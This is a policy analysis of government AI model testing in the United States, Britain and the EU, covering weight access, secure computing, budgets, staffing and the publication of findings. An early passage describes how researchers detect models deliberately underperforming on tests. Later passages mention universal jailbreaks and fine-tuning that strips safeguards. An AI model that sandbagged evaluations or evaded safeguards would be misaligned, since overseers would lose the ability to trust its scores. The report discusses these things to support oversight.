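A laboratory with its own copy of the weights can run classified tests that the developer never sees. This matters most for tests about nuclear weapons, because a well-chosen question can itself reveal a secret. The laboratory can also keep the copy and run the old model for comparison after the developer has withdrawn it.

Access to the weights also lets researchers look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. They can record the model's internal signals when it gives a wrong answer on purpose and compare them with its signals during, say, a chemistry test. If the same signals appear in both, researchers have reason to doubt a low score. In 2025 the AI Security Institute compared ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. This kind of testing isn't routine yet, and an ambiguous signal doesn't prove that a model is underperforming on purpose.

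Another use is to check whether further training removes a safeguard. In October 2026 the institute published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but further training by someone else might undo its effect. That risk is among the most important things to know about a model that anyone can download, and testers can't fully check it through a chat window.

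### Computers to run them and protect them

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The Federation of American Scientists, in its plan for an enlarged CAISI, cites an estimate that a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced graphics processors would be enough to evaluate frontier models. Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1.

The estimate seems reasonable. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has two terabytes of weights, which would fill the memory of 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Running the model takes more memory, but a cluster of 128 processors could still run several copies at once, and one of 512 could test several companies' models side by side.

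Security is the harder part. The think tank RAND grades the protection of model weights on a scale from one to five. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that an organisation could put in place within six to 12 months to protect against organised criminals and dishonest insiders. Security Level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states when stealing the model is one of their top priorities. The Federation wants this level for the core of the cluster, which would also be air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks.

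A thief could copy two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, which is still enough to send test results as text, the same theft would take about six months. An air gap removes the network connection altogether, but an employee could still leave with a copy on a pocket-sized drive.

A government site can be secret and still be insecure. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it had obtained from the NSA. Attackers used one of them in the WannaCry outbreak of May 2017, which forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The NSA would review models under the American AI Security Act.

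Keeping a second copy of a model's weights at a government site gives thieves a second target. If the developer's site and the government site each had an independent 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 4%. If the government site's chance were only 0.5%, the total would be about 2.5%. If the government kept five companies' weights in one place, a single break-in could expose them all.

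The Federation concludes that the enlarged centre would need a sufficiently secure cluster to host weights without an unacceptable risk of theft. That seems right for the most dangerous models. Under the Federation's plan, construction wouldn't begin until 12 to 18 months after the start, so the centre would borrow classified computers from the Department of Energy's laboratories for the first year or more.

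The government has taken some steps toward secure computing. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a presidential memorandum told agencies to plan for high-security computing, and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons has opened its first cloud service for secret nuclear information. The agency publishes no figures on the service's use or performance, so outsiders can't tell whether the service could run a frontier model.

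A laboratory doesn't need the highest security for all its work. It can run open-weight models on ordinary computers because their weights are already public. For most other models, testers can get much of what they need by using the model on the developer's servers with its safeguards turned off. The case for holding an unreleased model's weights is strongest when the laboratory needs to run a classified test that can't safely run anywhere else.

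### Testing without sharing secrets

A developer may be unwilling to share its model's weights with the government, and the government its test questions with the developer. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools, on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

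One possible method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. A test would work like this:

1. The developer and the laboratory agree on the test program and on exactly what may leave the enclave, such as a total score.
2. The hardware produces a digital fingerprint of the program inside, and both sides check that it is the one they agreed on.
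3. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the laboratory sends the questions the same way. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the agreed result and deletes the rest.

Testing inside an enclave works well for a set of questions with definite answers. It works much less well for a long hacking test, because testers need to read what the model did, change the tools and try again. If the enclave releases only a score, nobody can see that a question was flawed, but releasing full transcripts would reveal some of the secrets the enclave was supposed to protect.

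Secure enclaves still require some trust, because researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from supposedly sealed hardware, especially when they can physically handle the machine. The laboratory also has to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one the company will sell, perhaps by comparing a fingerprint of its weights with one from the company's own servers.

### Access by agreement

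Technical arrangements for access work only if the developer takes part. CAISI and UK AISI both depend on voluntary agreements, so a company can stop cooperating at any time. In September 2026, Britain found that another government can also obstruct access.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Kelly names the models launched that week as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior American official says in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* that this has been the policy with every new frontier model, and that the White House wants to secure American systems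 first.

UK AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. This is consistent with the policy if the policy only gives the Americans access first. But going second can leave British testers with almost no early access. If the American review lasts 30 days and the company launches the model on day 31, British testers get one day.

In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). This was only partly reassuring, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI provided better evidence in December, when it published its safeguards-off results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Britain evidently still gets some of OpenAI's newest models, though the results don't show when it received Astra. Narayan said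 that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Access by law

The European Union has a stronger legal position. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents on how a developer trained and tested a model. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents don't show whether the developer is obeying the law or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk.

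The Commission can ask for access through the developer's servers or by other suitable technical means, including access to source code. The article doesn't mention weights by name, so a developer might dispute a demand for them. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

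This power is too new for anyone to judge how well it works. Using it will require people who can get the most out of a model, in addition to the legal right to access one.

The AI Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the European market, which is when early testing is most useful. The Commission therefore probably can't demand access to a model that a company uses only internally, or one that it offers only to Americans, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1. A British tester with a working voluntary agreement may see a model weeks before a European official has any right to see it. But a request from the White House can't cancel a European legal duty, and a developer that wanted to avoid that duty would have to keep the model out of Europe.

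Ideally, a government would have both agreements with developers for early and informal work and a legal right to access for when cooperation fails. That right is much more useful if it covers models before release, as it would under the American AI Security Act.

### Foreign open-weight models

Once the developer of a foreign open-weight model publishes the weights, a laboratory can run the model privately, train it further and remove its safeguards without asking anyone. This is the deepest access testers can get, but everyone else gets it at the same time.

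CAISI has evaluated two Chinese models this way, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also worked with UK AISI on a preliminary assessment of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American closed-weight models (those whose developers don't release the weights) on hacking. Testers working this way usually lack the training information a cooperative developer could provide, so they may not know whether the model was trained on their questions.

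Testers' findings about an open-weight model can't delay its release, but defenders can use them to estimate how much time they have to prepare. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had about the same hacking skills as closed-weight models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a water company that learned in September 2026 what GPT-6 Astra could do had until between January and April 2027 to prepare for attackers using a similarly capable model without filters.

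It isn't clear that anyone acts on such results. The Wilson Center found no public record of how American agencies use CAISI's evaluations when they buy software or protect critical infrastructure.

### New York's testing centre

New York's state programme at Binghamton University, launched in November 2026, shows the limits of computing power without access to unreleased models. The programme can use Empire AI, a computing partnership worth $500 million according to Engadget. That should be enough to study open-weight models in depth. But the programme has no right to access unreleased models, so its scientists could learn more about the inner workings of GLM-5.2 than about the next model from OpenAI or Google.

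The state's RAISE Act will help a little. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The centre could use those reports to decide which released models to look at first.

To see a model earlier, the centre would need a voluntary agreement or a new law. Developers have little reason to volunteer because a state centre, unlike CAISI, can't offer classified knowledge about weapons or attackers in return. The state legislature could require access, but the FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would probably override that requirement.

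## Staff, pay and budgets

New York's testing centre has plenty of scientists but no early access to models. Five developers let CAISI test models before release, but its annual budget would fund UK AISI for less than two months.

### What the two institutes have now

People variously give CAISI's budget as $10 million, $15 million or $55 million a year. Each figure is correct for something.

| Figure | What it covers |
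|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress allowed for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September |
| $11 million | What NIST treats as CAISI's existing budget in its plans for 2027 |
| $15 million | The $10 million plus half of a two-year loan |
| $55 million | The least Congress set aside for all of NIST's AI research, including CAISI |

The statement accompanying the 2026 appropriation, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides both "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from House members who wanted more money for NIST, describes the split the same way.

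The Institute for Progress's $15 million figure includes a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government computing. CAISI received the loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so the $15 million figure is now out of date.

The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), puts the request at $28 million. The extra $1 million is probably an inflation adjustment that the officials seem to have counted as part of the increase.

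UK AISI is much larger than CAISI. The British science department, DSIT (2026), reported in July that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people. NIST counts 93 posts for all its AI work, and CAISI has only some of them.

American reports give different ratios for the funding gap between CAISI and UK AISI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. The two would be consistent if Transformer used a CAISI budget of $15 million and the Associated Press used $10 million, which would put UK AISI's budget at $80 million to $90 million a year.

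The British government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* doesn't give the number of years this covers. The money would increase the institute's annual budget by a little under half if spread over four years, or almost triple it if spent in one.

A larger budget doesn't immediately produce more testers, because Congress can approve a post long before anyone starts work in it. In fiscal year 2025, NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million, and it had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for 81 posts. A hiring freeze covered most of the federal government for much of that year, so both gaps were probably larger than usual.

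### What the proposed budgets would buy

The proposals for a larger CAISI differ by more than their annual totals suggest, because only one includes a new secure site.

| Proposal | Cost per year | Cost to set up | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration's 2027 request | $27 million | None listed | $135 million |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million | None listed | $130 million |
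| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | None listed | $420 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million | $155–275 million | $490 million to $1.05 billion |
| Third Way | At least $100 million | None listed | At least $500 million |

The Institute for Progress gives the most detail. It first estimates $52 million for staff to do CAISI's four main tasks, then adds support staff and 10% for other overheads. On top of that total, it allows 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Working backwards from $84 million gives these approximate amounts:

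- $65 million for staff;
- $6 million for other overheads;
- $7 million for contracts and grants;
- $6 million for computing.

At the institute's average of $350,000 per person, including benefits and support costs, $65 million would pay for about 185 people. The estimate has no separate line for a building.

The computing budget looks like the least certain part of this estimate. The median cost of a run on UK AISI's Zero Energy range is $168. At that price, $5.7 million would buy about 34,000 runs a year, or more than 300 for each of 108 new models. But UK AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If informative runs cost ten times as much, CAISI could afford about 31 per model, fewer than the 42 runs of each version that testers need to detect a rise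 in success rate from 30% to 60%.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes hiring 80 to 150 technical staff. At $350,000 each, they would cost $28 million to $53 million a year, leaving more than half of the proposed annual budget for other staff, computers and security. The set-up money would pay for items such as the air-gapped cluster, which a government doesn't need at the start if it tests mostly on developers' servers.

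Sexton, writing for Third Way, doesn't break down his $100 million figure. He takes it from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, and the draft Great American AI Act. The figure is a sign that people with different politics agree, but it is weak evidence of what testing costs. Representative Obernolte, who co-wrote the draft, has since proposed $20 million a year in his separate bill to give CAISI a basis in law. He offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money separately.

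The Institute for Progress also says the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. That figure looks too high, because federal spending is only about four times British public spending, which would make the equivalent about $350 million. Matching Britain's share is also a poor guide to what CAISI needs, since a test of GPT-6 Astra costs the same in a large country as in a small one.

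The administration's $27 million is closest to the institute's limited version, which would run basic tests but have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. Testers' pay may be a small part of a testing budget. Of the additional $16 million, NIST planned to spend about $5 million on salaries and benefits, nearly $6 million on contracts and other services, and most of the rest on equipment, communications and utilities. With the extra money, NIST expected CAISI to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four.

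Finding more money for CAISI within NIST would be difficult. The Institute for Progress suggests moving some from NIST's main research account, most of which the agency's leaders can spend flexibly. But the House's draft budget for 2027 would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million in 2026 to $725 million, according to Gates and Szakal's figures. An extra $57 million for CAISI would then have to come from laboratories whose budgets were already being cut.

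### Does a one-time review need fewer people?

With one-time reviews, the government doesn't pay to re-test old models, and borrowed experts can return to their usual jobs afterward. If it reviewed only models that took the lead on Epoch AI's index, four testers could do a 30-day review about every seven weeks and have more than a third of their time left for other work.

If the government reviewed nine models a month, the saving would mostly disappear. It would need 36 testers, who at $350,000 each would cost $12.6 million a year, whether CAISI employed them or the NSA lent them. The NSA's budget is secret, so under the American AI Security Act, the public might never see this cost. Congress might also not notice that the borrowed specialists had stopped doing some of their usual work.

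The Institute for Progress estimates annual staff costs of $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. A government that wanted only one-time reviews could save part of the $13.7 million, but it would still need staff to write most of the tests.

Review staff would also need to be ready in advance. Federal agencies take about 100 days on average to hire someone, so an agency couldn't wait until a developer submitted a model to start hiring testers for a 30-day review. It could bring in a contractor faster if it already had a contract, but it would still need officials who could judge the contractor's work.

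One-time reviews need fewer staff than a permanent laboratory only if the government reviews few models or accepts less thorough tests. Otherwise, they rely on permanent staff paid from another organisation's budget.

### Why hiring is hard

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily make more money in the private sector. Senior researchers at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year, including shares.

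NIST's planned salaries are far below that. Of its 34 proposed posts for CAISI, 31 are for scientists, engineers and other professionals at $143,913 or $169,279 a year. One is for a senior specialist in offensive hacking at the higher rate. The Institute for Progress thinks that $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, is a reasonable average for technical staff and that senior researchers would need more.

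Shares in AI companies can be a bigger obstacle to hiring than salary. Federal law generally makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that could directly affect their finances, so someone who owns shares in OpenAI must usually sell them before testing its models, or stay away from that work. The government can let officials who have to sell postpone the capital gains tax, but that doesn't help them find a buyer for shares in a private company or replace the unvested shares they gave up when they left.

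Ethics rules add a further delay. A federal employee must generally avoid matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency decides that the government's interest outweighs the concern. A former Google researcher who joins CAISI might therefore be unable to test Google's models for the first year. CAISI could manage this with 100 testers, but a centre with only a few might have to test Google's models without the person who understands them best.

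Anyone who needs classified information must have a security clearance, and the checks for a top-secret clearance can take more than six months. Clearances are generally available only to citizens, which excludes many of the foreign researchers who work for American AI companies. A laboratory can reduce this problem by starting new staff on unclassified work, such as testing open-weight models. A 30-day review at the NSA avoids the wait because nearly all work there requires a clearance, so the staff already have them.

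### Ways to recruit

The government can already avoid some of these limits. NIST can appoint a few senior scientists above the ordinary pay cap, and the Federation wants CAISI to use retention bonuses and direct hiring, which skips parts of the usual competition. These powers could speed up hiring and raise pay by tens of thousands of dollars. The pay still wouldn't match shares in a successful AI company, so CAISI would depend on people who want the work for reasons other than money.

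Kratsios favours "tours of duty", in which experts join the government for a limited time. These tours keep a laboratory's knowledge current and ask people to give up high pay for only a few years. However, a laboratory with 100 technical staff on two-year tours has to replace 50 every year. If it starts looking only when someone leaves, and each replacement takes 100 days to hire, about 14 posts will be empty at any time. Four-year tours would halve the number of empty posts and give people more time to use what they had learned.

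CAISI could also borrow staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and many nonprofits can lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. CAISI could use the act to bring in a professor or a researcher from an eligible nonprofit evaluator. AI companies can't lend staff under the act, which prevents the worst conflicts of interest but also excludes most people who have trained a frontier model. Other agencies can also lend staff to CAISI or pay it to run tests for them. The Institute for Progress considers these methods useful in the short term but too small to support even its limited version of CAISI.

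Congress could also create a NIST Foundation by passing the EPIC Act. This nonprofit could accept money from companies and philanthropies and use it for fellowships and partnerships. It could also pay for training that CAISI's budget can't cover. But if OpenAI or Google became a major donor, it would help pay for people who test its models. Congress could reduce this problem by banning donations from developers that CAISI tests.

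The proposed National AI Laboratory, which could hire outside the civil service, is probably the best way to employ specialists the government will need for decades. Its staff would still need clearances and rules about owning shares, since higher salaries don't remove conflicts of interest.

UK AISI shows that a government can recruit many technical people without matching company pay. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which combined an ordinary civil service salary with a technical allowance. The top figure is close to the American pay cap. A DSIT advertisement for a research leader also offers an employer pension contribution of 28.97%, worth about £20,000 a year on a £70,000 salary.

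DSIT has also set up a team to recruit AI experts into government. Pay at AI companies is generally lower in London than in San Francisco, which makes it easier for UK AISI to compete for staff. But UK AISI also offers its researchers early access to models, a large technical team and, until now, fairly stable support from ministers. CAISI can offer early access too, and could offer the other two if Congress and the White House wanted it to.

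UK AISI will soon have more competition for staff from other parts of the British government. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, and £165 million for a biosecurity initiative. Both will try to hire some of the people UK AISI hopes to recruit with its extra £120 million.

### The removal of Collin Burns

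In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who had worked on frontier models, became director of CAISI. Transformer describes him as highly respected. The White House removed him four days after he started.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer adds that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Department of War.

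Burns's recent work for Anthropic created a conflict of interest. Anthropic had just given a few organisations access to Mythos, the most dangerous model available. Under the usual rules, Burns would have had to stay out of decisions about Anthropic for a year or get special permission to take part. Without that permission, the director could not have helped decide what to do about Mythos, which would have been a serious problem. Other developers might also have hesitated to share secrets with someone who had recently worked for a competitor.

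But the government had ordinary ways to deal with this. Burns could have sold any shares he owned in Anthropic and left decisions about the company to a deputy. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer still listed as CAISI's head of AI safety in July, used to lead a research team at OpenAI. The administration accepted a former OpenAI employee in a senior technical role but not a former Anthropic employee as director. A director has more power, which could justify a stricter rule, but the reports suggest that officials objected mainly to Anthropic.

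Chris Fall replaced Burns about a week later. He had long experience of managing government science, having run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and been a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that manages federal research centres. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) mentions no job at an AI developer. He had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic or OpenAI, but he would have had to rely more on his staff for technical judgements about frontier models.

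Fall left in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman took over as acting head while continuing to direct NIST, an agency of about 2,500 people. CAISI still had no permanent director in November, and the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, CNA reported. That would be a serious loss for an organisation with a few dozen staff.

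These changes make recruitment harder at every level. A researcher who leaves an AI company for CAISI may give up unvested shares, accept a large pay cut and wait months for a clearance. After Burns, that person also has to consider that the White House might object to a former employer they had disclosed from the start. Higher salaries would compensate for some of this risk, but it would cost less to publish a list of the connections that rule a candidate out and check each candidate against it before making an offer.

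## Authority, independence and publication

Even a fully staffed CAISI couldn't make anyone act on its findings. The effect of a finding depends partly on the law and partly on whether companies, officials and the public trust the people who produced it.

### Advising, requiring fixes and stopping a release

| Power | Example | If the developer disagrees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | CAISI and UK AISI today | It can release the model anyway | Companies and officials can ignore the advice |
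| Require fixes | The NSA's review in the American AI Security Act | It must generally make the fixes before deploying the model | Someone has to define a good enough fix |
| Stop a release | The Commerce Secretary's emergency order in the FRONTIER Act | It must keep the model back while it challenges the order | A mistake is expensive, and companies may tell testers less |

Requiring fixes is a mild compromise only if the developer can make them. A developer can fix a specific vulnerability in a day or two. But an order to make jailbreaks impossible would amount to a ban, because no developer could comply with it. UK AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

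An order to fix a model needs a target that testers can measure. One possible measure is the time it takes experts to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's first report on trends in AI, from December 2025, found that this time rose from minutes to several hours for the institute's own experts between two generations of models. A law could require a model to withstand a week of attempts by five skilled testers to find such a jailbreak. Choosing the number of testers and the time limit would be as much a political decision about risk as a technical one.

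### Cooperation or compulsion

Castro argues that companies are more open with testers who can't block their products. That openness matters most for information that testers would take weeks to discover, such as which tools make a model most dangerous. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it is hard to punish a company for failing to mention this kind of information.

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports instead. It removes the names before sharing the lessons, and the FAA generally can't use a report to punish the pilot who sent it.

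People can ignore a tester that has no power. Transformer cites Politico's list of seven officials who discussed the government's response to Mythos, none from CAISI. CAISI's head held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday.

A rough calculation shows when giving testers the power to block a release is worth the loss of candour. Suppose advisory testers find 80% of the serious problems and developers fix three-quarters of those, or 60% of the total. Testers who could block a release until the developer had fixed everything they found would do better if they found more than 60% of the serious problems. In general, if advisory testers find a share *d* of the problems and developers fix a share *c* of those, testers with the power to block a release do better when they find a share greater than *d* × *c*.

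If developers already fix almost every problem, forcing them to do so adds little, and even a small loss of candour makes compulsion worse than advice. The calculation also leaves out harmless models that testers block by mistake. On the other hand, it treats every problem as equally serious, but developers are most likely to refuse the most expensive fixes. It is much harder for them to accept that a flagship model needs three more months of work than that a filter is leaky. That is a good reason to reserve the power to stop a release for a few very dangerous capabilities and to rely on advice for the rest.

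There is also an option between advice and compulsion. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. But when it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. Congress could require developers to answer CAISI's recommendations in the same way before a release. A developer could still refuse, but officials would learn of the refusal and the reasons for it while they could still act.

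Separating testers from decision-makers, as NASA and the FAA do, should also protect candour. CAISI is already separate from the bureau that issued the Fable 5 directive, but both belong to the same department. After June 2026, a developer could reasonably worry that anything it told CAISI might reach officials who could take its product off the market. The United States may therefore have the drawbacks of both systems, where companies fear CAISI while officials don't listen to it.

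### What developers have changed

In the clearest case of a change before release, Anthropic redesigned its filters after CAISI and UK AISI attacked successive versions of them. OpenAI also repaired ChatGPT Agent quickly after CAISI reported two flaws, though the product was already public. The credits to UK AISI in the companies' safety documents are weaker evidence, because a list of vulnerabilities doesn't show what the companies did about each one.

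These cases are evidence that advice can work, but they were easy cases, because each repair improved the product and took little time. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. None of these accounts describes a government finding that made a developer retrain a model or cancel a launch. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it gave its own tests as the reason. So developers will often fix a filter when a government tester asks, but we know much less about whether they would give up a launch.

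### What CAISI stopped publishing

The Commerce Department announced CAISI's three new testing agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month, the department removed the section about the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

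On 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal was the first to report a limit on CAISI's publications. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises his article. He reported that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but a White House spokeswoman who replied to it did not deny the report and spoke only of a "whole-of-government effort".

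The Associated Press wrote that Congress started asking about the missing reports in August, but at least one senator had asked sooner. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's role in testing. He wanted CAISI to publish because its reports help other researchers and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

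In November, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, as the centre's own publications show:

- CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 must have come out after the June order, because Z.ai released the model a week after the Journal's report.
- On 23 July the centre published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
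- On 16 October it published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act without instructions, written with the NSA and CISA.
- On 24 November, 16 days after Burke's article, it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps a person do something dangerous.

Reports on named American models seem to be missing. All three evaluations from 2026 that the Wilson Center lists are of Chinese models. Either the June order exempted foreign models, or officials approved those reports one at a time. The order's effect is harder to judge. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But both evaluations that Budd cited, from September 2025 and May 2026, were of DeepSeek's models, so CAISI may have stopped publishing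 evaluations of American models well before June.

A cautious report can still be informative, as the Kimi K3 assessment shows. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, one of its tests used 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The leading American models, with their safeguards off, scored 76.2% on average, and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

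The report gives results for the American models only as a group. A bank can learn that open-weight models still lag, but not which American model is the most capable attacker. There may be a decent security reason for this. Grouping the results also means that CAISI criticises foreign products by name and protects domestic ones, so foreign readers have a reason to suspect marketing even when the numbers are right.

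### Reporting to the White House

Burke also wrote that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Her sources were two former government officials with direct knowledge, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. She didn't name the office, and the White House didn't answer her specific questions about the centre. The two sources' accounts are reasonable evidence, though weaker than a document would be. Reuters later reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, which is consistent with Burke's report.

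Closer contact could be an improvement, because most of the people who decided about Fable 5 in June hadn't tested it. Some of the people Burke consulted think working near the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Federation of American Scientists similarly suggested making the director of CAISI+ the president's principal adviser on AI risks.

The Federation, by contrast, wanted the law to establish that role. If a director's duties are in a statute, everyone knows whom the director advises. Under an informal arrangement, a White House aide could ask for a softer sentence in a report about a friendly company, or a harsher one about a company in dispute with the government, and leave no record of the request. Critics told the Associated Press that they feared findings might be muted to please the industry. After the administration's dispute with Anthropic,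 the risk that findings might be made harsher to suit the government deserves as much attention.

Other changes that year made both risks harder to dismiss. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said in an October letter that the Commerce Department had removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August (Senator Wyden's office, 2026). He was mainly worried about the census, but he named NIST among the agencies affected. The removal doesn't prove that anyone interfered, but it takes away a rule that a CAISI scientist could have cited when refusing to change a result. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and the influence of outside interests were already damaging trust in the administration's oversight of AI.

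As a simple protection, testers could sign and date their technical findings and send them to the White House and the relevant committees of Congress at the same time. This would prevent officials from quietly rewriting a finding while leaving them free to disagree with it.

### What a statute would add

No law makes the centre independent, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. Successive Commerce Secretaries created and reorganised it by announcement, and another could close it the same way. Transformer notes that its responsibilities aren't codified. No law protected the director whom the White House removed in April.

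A statute would help, but the Pentagon's independent testing office shows that a legal requirement can fail. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether new weapons work, and the law requires it to put its annual reports online. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office has taken the reports down, including some that had been public for years. Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier ordered cuts that removed about 74% of the office's staff and nearly 80% of its budget.

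A legal duty to publish can fail if nobody enforces it, and a tester can keep its mandate but lose most of its staff. But the law gave Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, the Democrats who demanded an explanation, a specific duty to cite, while Budd could only make a request.

UK AISI has no statute of its own either, yet it publishes far more. Its 2026 reports name the American models it tested and give their success rates. They also describe how its own tests went wrong in July. Americans have to read a British report to learn how well GPT-6.2 Astra can hack. Publication depends on ministers and on companies that give access voluntarily, so a future government could end it as easily as the White House paused CAISI's reports.

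### The NSA's double role

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps set the classified threshold for a covered frontier model, and its director decides which models pass it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that this concentrates authority without any outside check, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

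If a programming error made ten tasks in the secret benchmark impossible, every model would fail them, and a dangerous model might stay below the threshold. Researchers would probably notice such an error in a public benchmark and complain, but only the people who built the secret benchmark can inspect it.

The NSA's interests are another reason for a check. Because the agency breaks into foreign networks, it might be tempted to designate a model as covered to get early access to it. But its discretion is limited, since the Treasury and CISA share in setting the threshold and the director has to consult other officials before deciding. All of those officials are within the executive branch.

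Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres as outside assessors. The centres' contracts restrict work for other clients, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, where outside assessors check the security of cloud services before the government approves them. Liu accepts that another step would take time, but thinks the delay would be manageable because the centres already have contracts, technical staff and secure buildings.

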